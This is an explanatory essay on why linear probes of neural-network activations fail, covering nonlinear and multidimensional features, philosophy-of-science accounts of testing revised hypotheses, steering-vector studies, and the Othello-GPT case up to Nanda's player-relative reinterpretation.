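# Nonlinear and Multidimensional Features as Explanations for Failed Linear Probes

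## Linear probes and what a failed one shows

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity to find out whether that activity carries some piece of information, such as whether a statement is true or which day of the week a text mentions. If the probe predicts the information well, researchers usually conclude that the network represents it. If the probe does badly, they can conclude that the information isn't there, or they can still maintain that the network represents it but change their account of how. They can argue that the information takes up several dimensions instead of one, or that the network encodes it nonlinearly, so that no weighted sum of the activity recovers it.

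Explaining a failed linear probe by proposing a nonlinear or multidimensional feature has sometimes led to real discoveries about how networks store information. It is also very easy to do, because a researcher can always propose a more complicated code than the ones already ruled out. The value of the new explanation depends on whether it leads to new predictions and whether tests confirm them.

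### Activations, features and probes

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, which the next layer takes as input. A language model has one activation per layer for every token (a word or part of a word), so "layer 12, last token" identifies a single activation. An activation with d numbers can be treated as a point in d-dimensional space. In large language models, d is in the thousands.

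A feature is a property of the input that researchers take the network to represent. It is hard to define the word more precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tried three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, or any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They wrote with the third in mind and admitted that it is slightly circular. The choice of definition affects how to interpret a failed probe, because if any function of the input counts as a feature, then every network has endless features that a linear probe cannot recover, and failing to recover one of them is unsurprising.

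To train a probe, a researcher runs many inputs through the network, saves the activation h for each one, attaches a label to each (past or present tense, say), and fits

$$\text{softmax}(Wh + b).$$

Here W is a table of weights with one row per possible label, and b is a list of constants, one per row. Each row gives a score, a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates plus that row's constant, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. With two labels, a single vector w and a single constant b are enough. The probe outputs "yes" where w·h + b is above zero and "no" elsewhere, so it divides activation space in two with a flat boundary.

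Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared such probes to thermometers. A probe takes a reading at one place in the network, and fitting W and b does not change the network. They also pointed out that the fitting is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one.

Alain and Bengio placed linear probes along ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes. The probe at the input got the class wrong 99% of the time, barely better than guessing. The error then fell almost without interruption from layer to layer, reaching 31% near the end. Yet no layer can add information about the photograph that the pixels lacked. This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory: if Z depends on X only through Y, then Z carries no more information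 about X than Y does. The pixels therefore held all the information about the photograph that the network used to classify it, even though a linear probe on them failed. The later layers put that information into a more usable form. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion next to a dump of hexadecimal digits. The digits hold more information than the picture, but a person could not read them quickly enough to escape the lion.

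To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio pooled each channel over the height and width of the image, which would reduce the original photograph to three numbers. A good part of the probes' failure on early layers may therefore come from the pooling and have little to do with nonlinearity.

### What counts as failure

A probe's score is meaningful only when compared with a baseline. With two equally common labels, guessing gets 50%. If 90% of inputs are labeled "no", a probe that always outputs "no" gets 90% and has learned nothing about the activations. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, asks whether an accuracy of 87.8 is high or low, which depends on the baseline.

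An untrained network is a more demanding baseline than guessing, because even random layers pass along a lot of information. In Alain and Bengio's small network for reading handwritten digits, the untrained layers reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%. Some researchers also compare the probe with human performance, or with a separate model trained directly on the task, to see how good a score is possible.

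A probe can also beat chance when the representation lacks the concept being probed, as *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports. When the concept was uncorrelated with the network's main task, the probe's accuracy was about 50%, the level expected by chance. Accuracy rose with the correlation because the probe used the main-task feature as a proxy for the concept.

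### The smallest true failure

Four points are enough to make a linear probe fail on information that is plainly there. Let an activation have two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, each either +1 or −1, and let the label be their product. The label is then +1 when the coordinates agree and −1 when they differ. (This is the exclusive-or problem, XOR, with the labels rewritten.)

Suppose some linear classifier got all four points right. At (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) its score must be positive, so w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + b > 0. Adding the two gives 2b > 0. At the other two points the score must be negative, and adding those two inequalities gives 2b < 0. No constant b satisfies both, so no such classifier exists. Three out of four is possible, however:

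| Point | Label x₁x₂ | Score x₁ + x₂ − 1 | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | +1 | +1 | yes |
| (+1, −1) | −1 | −1 | yes |
| (−1, +1) | −1 | −1 | yes |
| (−1, −1) | +1 | −3 | no |

The usual way of training a probe won't find this linear classifier, even though it has 75% accuracy. The notes *Deep Feedforward Networks* work through the version with labels 0 and 1 and a least-squares fit. The weights come out as zero and the constant as one half, so the fitted model outputs one half for every input. By symmetry, softmax cross-entropy loss gives the same result on these four points, so the trained probe performs exactly at chance with either loss.

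The 75% figure matters in practice because real data are rarely so symmetrical. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* observed that a probe can reach about 75% on XOR just by computing OR. A score of 70% on an XOR label is well above guessing, but it is not evidence that the network has computed the XOR. The commenter reported a score above 75% in Pythia-70m, a small language model, only at the last layer and at training step 16,000.

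If the probe is also given the product x₁x₂ as a third coordinate, it can classify all four points correctly with a weight of 1 on the product and 0 on everything else. A small neural network can compute an equivalent coordinate from x₁ and x₂, namely |x₁ + x₂| − 1, which is +1 where they agree and −1 where they differ. Two hidden units are enough to compute the absolute value, one for the positive part of x₁ + x₂ and one for the negative part. The course notes *Breaking Through* explain that, in general, hidden layers transform the input into new coordinates in which the classes can be separated.

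A nonlinear probe can use products, thresholds or other curved functions of the activation. Nonlinear probes find things that linear ones miss. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites 2021 work by White and colleagues in which a nonlinear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes, across several languages.

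A flexible probe may learn the task itself. Belinkov describes a control, introduced by Hewitt and Liang in 2019, that trains the same probe on randomised labels, which it can only memorise, and subtracts its score on those from its score on the real labels. This difference tended to be large for linear probes and small for nonlinear ones, so some of the nonlinear probes' accuracy may come from memorising. An arbitrarily powerful probe also measures only whether the information is present in any form, and by the data processing inequality the input always contains at least as much of that information as any later layer. The success of a sufficiently powerful probe may therefore provide very little evidence about what the network has done with its input.

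### Versions of the linear representation hypothesis

Researchers use linear probes partly because the probes take little compute and are unlikely to give misleading results, and partly because many expect networks to store features linearly. This expectation is called the linear representation hypothesis. The term became common after Elhage and colleagues used it. Lee and colleagues counted 5 papers containing it by the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025.

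Elhage and colleagues call a representation linear if each feature has its own direction in activation space. When several features are present, with strengths x₁, x₂ and so on and directions W₁, W₂ and so on, the activation is the sum

$$x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$$

The classic evidence for linear representation is word-vector arithmetic, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector near "queen". The features may be very complicated functions of the input, since only the step from features to activation has to be linear.

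Elhage and colleagues expect networks to represent features linearly mainly because the next layer can use linear features easily. Each neuron in that layer starts by taking a weighted sum of the activation, so it can detect a linear feature in one step. *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Superposition* (Işık, 2026) gives a toy example in which a layer checks for the directions that represent "Michael", "Jordan" and the full name, then adds a vector for playing basketball. A network would need extra layers to decode a nonlinear code. Elhage and colleagues think such codes will generally be inefficient, but this is an intuition about efficiency and doesn't rule them out.

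A network can also store more linear features than it has dimensions. A high-dimensional space contains a huge number of directions that are almost perpendicular to one another, and storing features along them is called superposition. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features can be exponential in the number of neurons. However, the features interfere with one another, so when one is active, the others look slightly active too. A probe can therefore lose some accuracy even when the features are encoded linearly.

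Elhage and colleagues also concede that whether a representation is linear depends on what one counts as a feature, and that even their own nonlinear examples can be described as linear with "more exotic features". For the four points, it is enough to treat each one as its own class instead of grouping them into two. A linear classifier can then classify all four correctly.

A failed probe is stronger evidence against the hypothesis when the hypothesis is stated more strongly. Lewis Smith separated two versions in 2024, which Lee and colleagues set out as definitions. The strong version holds that all the features a network uses are linear directions, while the weak version holds only that some are. One solid counterexample refutes the strong version, and Lee and colleagues list several, including recurrent networks that store a token's position in the size of a vector. The weak version is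 almost impossible to refute, because a defender can reply that any feature a probe fails on was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim tied to a named model, layer, feature and dataset.

### Linear is not the same as one-dimensional

Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Toy Models*, revisited the definition in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* in July 2024. He wrote that it had conflated the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they are linear in the mathematical sense. Linear here means that combining features adds their vectors and making a feature more intense scales its vector up. Olah thought the claim about linearity was much deeper, and a feature can satisfy it while occupying a plane or a larger space.

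Suppose a network stores the time of day as a point on a circle in some plane of its activation space, like the tip of a clock's hour hand. A linear probe trained to predict the hour as a number from 1 to 12 will do badly, because 12 and 1 are neighbours on the circle but far apart as numbers. A linear probe trained to predict the point's horizontal and vertical positions will recover them exactly, using one weighted sum for each. A twelve-way linear classifier also works, since a straight line can separate any one hour from the other eleven. This fits Olah's remark that probing for one fixed value of a multidimensional feature still means looking for a direction.

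Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found the days of the week laid out in a circle of this sort. They describe their features as linear in that each lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace, and nonlinear only in that the subspace has more than one dimension. They count a feature as multidimensional only if no rotation or shift splits it into features that vary independently. Latitude and longitude, if they vary independently, are therefore just two one-dimensional features.

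A linear classifier cannot learn the product of two coordinates, however long it is trained. The two points labelled +1 lie on opposite sides of the two labelled −1, so no direction represents whether the coordinates agree.

Multidimensionality and nonlinearity are different explanations for a failed probe, although people sometimes offer them together. If the feature is multidimensional and linear, a linear probe should succeed given better targets or more outputs. If the code for a variable is nonlinear, linear probes for it should keep failing, while a suitable nonlinear probe should succeed. Olah expected most interpretability work to adapt to multidimensional features with little change, but thought that representations that broke mathematical linearity would mean going "back to the drawing board".

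### What has to hold for a probe to succeed

Nonlinearity is only one of the things that can go wrong. A researcher who expects a linear probe to succeed is relying on all of these:

- The network has the information. It may never have computed the property, or it may have thrown the relevant part of the input away.
- The variable is the right one. In the four-point example a probe for x₁ gets everything right on the very activations where a probe for the product fails.
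- The labels measure the variable. Belinkov notes that a dataset is an imperfect stand-in for the task it is meant to capture, and a vague concept or careless labelling puts a ceiling on any probe's score.
- The layer and the position are right. In ResNet-50 the same kind of probe, for the same labels, went from 99% error to 31% depending on where it sat.
- The training worked. Convexity rules out getting stuck, but a probe with thousands of weights and a few hundred examples can fit its training data perfectly and fail on new inputs.
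- The encoding is linear.

A failed probe shows that at least one assumption on this list is false, but not which one. Anyone who concludes from the failure that the encoding must be nonlinear has implicitly assumed that the other five hold. Concluding that the network doesn't represent the feature also singles out one assumption without ruling out the rest.

Belinkov documents the second habit in the early literature. Hupkes and colleagues wrote in 2018 that low accuracy suggests the information is not represented in the network's hidden state. Adi and colleagues, writing in 2017, were more careful. They said that a property no classifier can predict is not encoded, but added that it might still be encoded, just not in a useful form, given how the representation is likely to be used. This qualification is reasonable but weaker than it looks, because what counts as useful depends on what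 the rest of the network can do with the activation, and the rest of the network is nonlinear.

### Decodable information and used information

A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe found. Ravichander and colleagues, whose 2021 experiments Belinkov describes, built training data in which a linguistic property was the same in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the resulting networks. Lee and colleagues separate claims about how a representation forms from claims about what the later layers do with it, and probes provide evidence only about the first.

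Testing whether a model uses information requires an intervention, in which the researcher changes an activation in the middle of a run and checks whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. One common method is patching, or interchange intervention, which copies an activation from one run into another. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of a model completing "the capital of France is". If patching in activations from "the capital of Italy is" switches the answer from Paris to Rome, the patched part carries the information that distinguishes the two prompts. This test cannot detect information the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. Other interventions delete part of an activation (ablation) or add a vector to push the output in some direction (steering).

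Results from interventions don't always agree with results from probes. In a 2018 study that Belinkov reviews, Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for whether a subject is singular or plural to adjust a language model's activations. The model then did better on examples designed to test verb agreement, which is good evidence that it uses the information the probe found. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues trained linear probes for properties such as parts of speech, removed from the activations the directions that the probes relied on, and repeated the process many times. But high probe accuracy beforehand did not necessarily mean a large drop in the model's performance afterwards, and they concluded that probes don't always find what the model uses. Their method removes only what linear probes can find, though, so a small drop could also mean that the model was relying on a nonlinear copy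 of the property.

Interventions can also test a claim of nonlinearity. In the four-point example, if a network's output depends on the product x₁x₂, flipping the sign of either coordinate should flip the output, and flipping both should leave it unchanged. In a network that uses x₁ alone, flipping x₂ would change nothing and flipping both would flip the output. A linear probe scores the same on both networks, perfectly on each coordinate and at chance on the product.

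## When a hypothesis changed after failure can still be tested

A failed probe doesn't show which of the assumptions behind it is false. Philosophers of science have argued about the same problem for more than a century, mostly with examples from physics. They have proposed ways to judge a hypothesis changed after a failed test, and most of these apply to neural networks.

### Duhem, Quine and the choice of what to blame

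In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, the French physicist Pierre Duhem gives an example from optics. F. E. Neumann had assumed that the vibrations in a ray of polarised light run parallel to its "plane of polarisation". Otto Wiener worked out that two beams meeting at a certain angle should produce alternating dark and light bands if Neumann was right. Wiener set up the beams, found no bands and concluded that Neumann was wrong.

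To predict the bands, however, Wiener also had to assume that the brightness of light depends on the average kinetic energy of its vibration, and that a photographic plate records that brightness. Assumptions like these, which a scientist needs to derive a prediction but isn't trying to test, are called auxiliary hypotheses. Henri Poincaré showed that Neumann's assumption is consistent with the experiment if brightness depends on the average potential energy instead. Duhem concluded that a physicist always tests a group of hypotheses together. When the prediction fails, at least one of them is wrong, but the experiment doesn't show which one.

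Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to diagnose a patient from symptoms of the whole body, rather than a watchmaker, who can take a watch apart and inspect each wheel. Someone with a failed probe is closer to the watchmaker than Duhem's physicist, because they can run the probe again at another layer, relabel the data, or train a small network whose internal code they already know. It is harder to check in isolation whether the code is linear, because any test requires a probe or an intervention with its own assumptions.

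In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), W. V. O. Quine extended Duhem's point about physics to all of our beliefs, which he thought are tested against experience together. He wrote that any statement "can be held true come what may" if we make drastic enough changes elsewhere, such as pleading hallucination or even revising a law of logic. But he also thought people prefer to disturb their other beliefs as little as possible. If we walked down Elm Street expecting brick houses and saw none, we would drop the belief that there were any there rather than change our physics.

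People often combine the two views under the name "Duhem–Quine thesis", which Gillies, in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, calls something of a misnomer. The difference matters for failed probes. Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, argues that Duhem's position does not imply that one can always save a hypothesis by adjusting something else. Duhem showed only that logic doesn't determine which hypothesis is at fault. Someone who blames a particular auxiliary hypothesis still has to find a replacement that fits the rest of the evidence, as Poincaré did. Saying that a probe failed because the feature "must be nonlinear" doesn't yet supply that replacement.

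### Neptune and Vulcan

In the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the path they had calculated from Newton's theory of gravity. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams, working independently, kept Newton's theory and changed an auxiliary hypothesis about which planets exist. They calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to pull Uranus off course. In September 1846 Johann Galle looked where Le Verrier had predicted the planet would be and found Neptune within a degree of that position.

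Le Verrier later tried the same thing with Mercury. Mercury's perihelion, the point in its orbit closest to the Sun, moves slowly around the Sun, and in 1859 Le Verrier reported that it was moving slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. He proposed that unseen matter inside Mercury's orbit was the cause. Astronomers spent decades looking for a planet there, which they named Vulcan, including during solar eclipses, when the Moon blocks the Sun's glare. A few people reported sightings, but nobody could confirm them. In 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's motion using general relativity, without an extra planet.

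Both planets were proposed to rescue Newton's theory after a failed prediction, and both proposals could be tested, although only one of the planets exists. So a hypothesis invented to rescue a theory can still be testable, and it may turn out to be false.

Karl Popper called a conjecture ad hoc if a scientist introduces it to explain one particular difficulty and nobody can test it independently, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018). Neither Neptune nor Vulcan was ad hoc in this sense, because astronomers had a specific part of the sky to search for each. An astronomer who said only that "something unseen" disturbs Mercury would have been making an ad hoc change. Saying that a network encodes a feature nonlinearly is about as informative as that, whereas saying that the label is the sign of the product of two specified coordinates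 is much more like proposing Vulcan, since it could turn out to be false.

Imre Lakatos, who developed Popper's approach, judged a whole series of changes instead of one at a time. Scientists in a research programme protect a "hard core" of claims by adjusting the auxiliary hypotheses around it. The programme is theoretically progressive if each new version predicts some new fact, and empirically progressive if observers then confirm those predictions. Predicting Neptune was progress of both kinds for Newton's theory, while predicting Vulcan was only theoretical progress. A programme degenerates when its defenders keep making changes that absorb known anomalies but predict nothing new. By this standard, one failed repair is not a serious problem. It is more worrying if a researcher responds to every failed probe by proposing a slightly more flexible code and never makes a prediction that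 could fail.

Elie Zahar distinguished three ways for a change to be ad hoc:

- It has no new testable consequences. This is close to Popper's sense.
- It has new consequences, but nobody has confirmed any of them, either because nobody has looked or because the results were negative. Neptune was in this position until Galle looked, and Vulcan never left it.
- It doesn't fit the guiding ideas of the programme it is meant to save. A plausible example is the theory that burning substances give off a material called phlogiston. Some substances gain weight when they burn, so defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston had negative weight.

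The third sense is more a matter of taste than the other two, but it is relevant to features. Researchers expect networks to store information in a form that later layers can easily use, and a code that the rest of the network couldn't use would be hard to reconcile with that expectation.

A successful prediction doesn't show that every assumption behind it is true, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples of false claims that led to impressive predictions include assumptions Adams and Le Verrier used to predict Neptune's position. Both started from a rule of thumb for planetary distances that put Neptune much too far from the Sun. Similarly, an intervention on a network can work even if the researcher is partly wrong about how the network encodes a feature.

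### Facts used to build a hypothesis

Popper and Lakatos counted a prediction as new only if nobody knew the fact when the theorist proposed the theory. By that standard, Einstein's 1915 explanation of Mercury's perihelion would oddly earn no credit as a prediction, because astronomers had known about it for more than fifty years. Zahar answered that Einstein did not use Mercury's motion to construct his theory, so that motion could still count in the theory's favour.

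Jarrett Leplin and others objected that the standing of a theory shouldn't depend on what the theorist was thinking. John Worrall later mostly avoided this problem by asking whether the theorist *needed* the fact to arrive at the theory, whether or not the theorist actually used it. Suppose a researcher sees a plot of activations for the twelve hours of the clock and then proposes that the network stores the hours in a circle. If someone could have derived the circle from the way hours repeat, without the plot, the plot can still support the hypothesis.

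Worrall also explained what kind of support a fact gives when the theorist needs that fact to build the theory. His example is the wave theory of light, whose core does not specify the wavelength of each colour. Physicists can calculate the wavelength of sodium light from the pattern of dark and light fringes it makes after passing through two slits. The theory with that wavelength then fits the fringes, but this does not test whether light is a wave, because the physicists chose the wavelength to make the theory fit. The fringes support the theory with that wavelength only if there is separate evidence that light is a wave. If the theory with the same wavelength also correctly predicts the pattern from a single slit, that result supports the wave theory itself.

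A nonlinear probe has thousands of free parameters, whereas the wave theory has only the wavelength. If a researcher trains the probe on the activations on which a linear probe failed, its accuracy on those activations supports the boundary it learned only if there is some other reason to think the network has such a code. Accuracy on new inputs does test a prediction, though a modest one if the new inputs closely resemble the old. A better test is to keep the fitted code fixed and use it to predict a different kind of result, such as what the model will output after an intervention.

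### Fitting known data can still be evidence

Some philosophers have concluded that a theory gets no support from facts that went into building it. Ronald Giere argued that such facts had no chance of refuting the theory. Colin Howson replied with the example of an urn that holds black and white tickets in unknown proportions. You draw a large number of tickets, putting each one back, and 30% of them are black. You then propose that about 30% of the tickets in the urn are black. The data support this hypothesis very well, even though you built it entirely from them.

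Deborah Mayo argues that the value of a test depends on how likely a false hypothesis would be to pass it. She calls a test severe if a false hypothesis would probably fail it. If you calculate a class's average exam score from the students' scores, your claim about the average is bound to fit the scores, but a false claim would not have fitted them, so the test is as severe as it could be. Mayo contrasts this with a study that compared many features of infants' upbringing with many later traits, such as nail-biting, and found some high correlations. With so many comparisons, some correlations were likely to turn up by chance. A researcher who tries nonlinear probes at every layer and reports the best one has the same problem.

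Fitting a theory to existing data can even have an advantage. Dellsén (2021), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, points out that scientists are less likely to have manipulated or fabricated data if they fitted the theory to the data afterwards. That advantage is small when the data are a network's activations, which anyone can recompute.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that fitting known data is a bad method only when it fails to guard against overfitting, or fitting the noise as well as the pattern. They imagine two scientists. Penny Predictor proposes a theory after seeing part of a data set, then accurately predicts the rest. Annie Accommodator sees all the same data before proposing hers. If we know nothing else about the two theories, Penny's success is some evidence that she didn't overfit.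 If both propose the same theory, or if we can compare the theories directly, it no longer matters which scientist predicted the data.

One way to compare them directly is a score due to Hirotugu Akaike, which estimates how well a model will predict new data:

$$\log \Pr(\text{data} \mid \text{best-fitting version of the model}) - k$$

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters. A more flexible model usually fits better, which raises the first term, but each extra parameter lowers the total.

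Suppose a researcher has 200 activations spread evenly over the four points in the example with coordinates x₁ and x₂, and a tenth of the labels at each point are wrong. A linear probe can do no better than give each label a probability of one half. A probe that also takes the product x₁x₂ as an input can give the correct label a probability of 0.9. A third probe, which has 1,000 weights and reads the whole activation, can memorise all 200 labels, including the wrong ones.

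| Probe | Log-probability of the labels | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear in x₁ and x₂ | −138.6 | 3 | −141.6 |
| With the product added | −65.0 | 4 | −69.0 |
| Large nonlinear probe | about 0 | 1,000 | about −1,000 |

Adding the product was a good change, even though the researcher made it after the linear probe failed and with all the data in hand. The large probe fits the data best, but switching to it was not a good change. Akaike's score is unreliable when there are more parameters than examples, so in practice researchers test large probes on held-out data, which puts them in Penny's position.

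### Definition 4 and the linear hypothesis

Lee and colleagues doubt that the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis deserves to be called a hypothesis, because no counterexample can refute it. They also explain why its successes don't establish a general law. Studies that seem to be about the same feature often measure different things. For example, one study of gender tested whether a model's vectors turn "king" into "queen", while another looked at gender bias in sentences about nurses. Results can also depend on the dataset. A well-known set of word vectors scored 75% on one collection of analogies and under 30% on a larger one. Models also keep changing. Physicists can gather evidence about the same universe for years, but a language model may be obsolete before anyone has finished studying it.

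Lee and colleagues therefore propose a stricter statement, their Definition 4. A researcher has to fix a model, a location l in it, a distribution D of inputs, and a feature. Specifying the feature means giving its possible values, the correct value y(x) for each input x, a loss function ℓ that scores errors, and a tolerance ε. With h(x) as the activation at l, the model linearly represents the feature there if some weights W and constants b satisfy

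$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\ell\left(Wh(x) + b,\; y(x)\right)\right] \le \varepsilon.$$

In words, the average loss must not exceed the tolerance. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, a tolerance of 0.05 requires at least 95% accuracy.

This covers what Lee and colleagues call the formation of a representation, and the second part of the definition covers its use. The researcher specifies an intervention on the activation, and the model counts as using the representation if the intervention changes the output in the corresponding way.

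Definition 4 makes the linear claim refutable, but the result depends on the tolerance. A linear classifier gets at most 75% accuracy on the four points, so the network counts as representing the product linearly with a tolerance of 0.25 but not with a tolerance of 0.2. A researcher who picks the tolerance after seeing the accuracy can get either answer. The definition also requires only that suitable weights exist, so a bad score from one trained probe doesn't refute the claim. Training can miss a better classifier, as it does on the four points.

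If the claim fails, then under the definition this feature is not linear in this model, at this location and on these data. A defender can no longer reply that the hypothesis covers only some features and that this isn't one of them. But the defender can still say that the feature is nonlinear, and the definition provides no way to test that. The part about use doesn't provide one either, because it applies only to representations that have already passed the linear test.

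Researchers could easily extend the definition by replacing the linear function with any function from a family they name in advance. If the family contains every possible function, the claim is true whenever the activation determines the label, so it gives no information about how the activation encodes the label. A claim restricted to a narrow family, such as circles in a single plane, can fail. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) supports this kind of extension. It describes the linear hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same, for instance whether rotating or stretching the activation space makes a difference. Researchers who state which representations they count as the same can check whether two studies make the same claim, and this requirement also applies to claims that aren't about linearity.

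### A test with steering vectors

*Behavior Is Not Representation* (Siddharth Shukla, 2026) turned the linear hypothesis into a statistical test. It compared steering vectors, each meant to push a model's output towards some concept, with the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to reconstruct activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. If a steering vector encodes a concept, breaking it down with an SAE should turn up that concept's feature more often than chance.

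Shukla tried this on 950 concepts with four ways of making steering vectors and five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small language model from Google. The right feature was among the top 20 for at most 0.4% of concepts, or about four of the 950. None of the 20 combinations of method and layer beat chance after a correction for multiple tests. Some methods produced vectors that seemed to match SAE features, but these were mostly features for formatting and syntax. The vectors trained by gradient descent changed the model's behaviour the most and were nearly perpendicular to the features for their concepts.

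This is a clear negative result, but as in Wiener's experiment, the prediction depended on more than the hypothesis under test. It also required the SAE to have a correctly labelled feature for each concept and to break down steering vectors correctly. There is good reason to doubt the second requirement. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) studied the same model and found two problems with putting steering vectors directly into an SAE.

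The first problem is that steering vectors differ from the activations the SAE was trained on. They are much shorter, so the constants in the SAE outweigh them. When Mayne and colleagues put in a vector of zeros, they got almost the same top features as for a steering vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction. The strongest feature was the same, at 89 for the zeros and 95 for the steering vector. Scaling the steering vector up didn't solve the problem, because researchers make these vectors by subtracting one set of activations from another, which removes components that all normal activations share.

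The second problem is that an SAE can only add features, while a steering vector may also involve subtracting them. Of the features that were active on either set of prompts, 51.2% were more active on the prompts that the vector was meant to steer away from. The SAE gives these features a value of zero. It can also make an irrelevant feature look important if that feature points roughly opposite to one that the vector suppresses.

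A third assumption is that there is only one right steering vector for each concept. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) found that steering vectors worked almost as well after perpendicular changes. If many different vectors have nearly the same effect, a steering vector can be almost perpendicular to a concept's feature even when the model represents the concept as a direction.

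A defender of the linear hypothesis can therefore attribute the failure to the SAE, and this defence can be tested. Mayne and colleagues suggest breaking down the two sets of activations separately and subtracting afterwards, which keeps the SAE's inputs normal and allows negative values. If the right features then appeared far more often, the failure would have come from the SAE. If the rate stayed near 0.4%, this defence would be much weaker. In the meantime, Shukla's result gives little reason to switch to a nonlinear hypothesis, since adding a fixed vector did change the model's behaviour.

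*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports a test that could have counted against nonlinearity as an explanation for failed linear readouts. It studied function vectors, which make a model carry out a task when added to its activations. These vectors sometimes worked even though a standard linear readout of the activations could not recover the answer. The researchers trained a small nonlinear probe on ten such cases, with randomised labels as a control. The probe succeeded in five. In the other five, no decoder they tried could recover anything, so nonlinearity explained half of the failures and the rest remained unexplained.

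### Four questions for a changed hypothesis

These arguments suggest four questions to ask when someone explains a failed linear probe by proposing a new kind of code. The example of a network that stores the hour as a position on a clock face shows what good answers look like.

1. Does the new hypothesis name a specific code? "The network stores the hour nonlinearly" is compatible with almost anything. "The hours lie in order around a circle in one plane" is not.
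2. Does it forbid some result on data not used to propose it? If a researcher proposes the circle after looking at eleven of the hours, the twelfth has to fall in the gap.
3. Does it predict an intervention? If the model uses the circle, turning the activation a quarter of the way round should move the model's answer by three hours.
4. Does the method fail on controls where it should fail? If the same procedure also finds a neat circle after someone shuffles the labels, then finding one in the real data is not evidence that the network put it there.

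## Failed probes explained without nonlinearity

The best-known failed linear probe comes from a network that plays the board game Othello. The researchers who trained the network concluded that it encoded the board nonlinearly. Within a year, others showed that a linear probe works almost perfectly if it is trained to predict a slightly different variable. A linear probe can also fail when it is trained to predict the right variable and the network stores that variable linearly.

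### Black and white discs

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A single move can change squares far away, so working out the current board from a list of moves takes some work.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each game was given as a list of squares, such as "D3, E3", with no information about the rules or the board, and the network learned to predict the next square. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy.

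To test whether the network represented the state of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Always guessing "empty" gives an error rate of 47%.

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7–28.9% errors | 20.4–23.1% errors |
| Nonlinear (one hidden layer) | 25.4–26.4% errors | 1.7–11.3% errors |

The ranges cover the eight layers. The linear probe did only slightly better on the trained network than on the untrained one, while the nonlinear probe got almost everything right by the seventh layer. The untrained network also served as a control for the nonlinear probe. The probe did not do well there, although it should have if it had been working out the board from traces of the moves.

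Li and colleagues then tested whether the network used the board state that the nonlinear probe decoded. They picked a square, adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe's output for that square changed to a different state, and let the network continue. They compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed as errors. Across 1,000 cases, the average fell from 2.68 errors without the intervention to 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game could produce, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. They concluded that the representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

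This conclusion was reasonable. The evidence supported it on two of the four questions to ask about a changed hypothesis, because the probe failed on a suitable control and the intervention worked. But the conclusion didn't specify the code. A probe with a hidden layer can compute many functions, and its success didn't show which one it had learned.

### Mine and yours

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes two possible explanations for these results. Either the network had a fundamentally nonlinear representation that its later layers could use directly, or it stored some simpler features linearly and the nonlinear probe was computing the colours from them. Nanda expected the second but thought the successful interventions were moderate evidence for the first. Chris Olah had predicted that the probe was computing on top of a linear representation,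 while Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, thought the representation was nonlinear.

Nanda found the answer by looking at individual neurons. One neuron in layer 5 seemed to respond on odd-numbered moves when D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even-numbered moves when the colours were reversed. Black usually plays the odd moves and white the even ones, so the neuron was responding to whether each disc belonged to the player about to move.

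Let t be +1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's. For an occupied square, let o be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. With black as +1 and white as −1, the colour of the disc is

$$c = t \times o.$$

If the network stores t and o linearly, recovering c with a linear probe is an XOR problem. Nanda suspected that Li's nonlinear probe had learned to compute the product of t and o.

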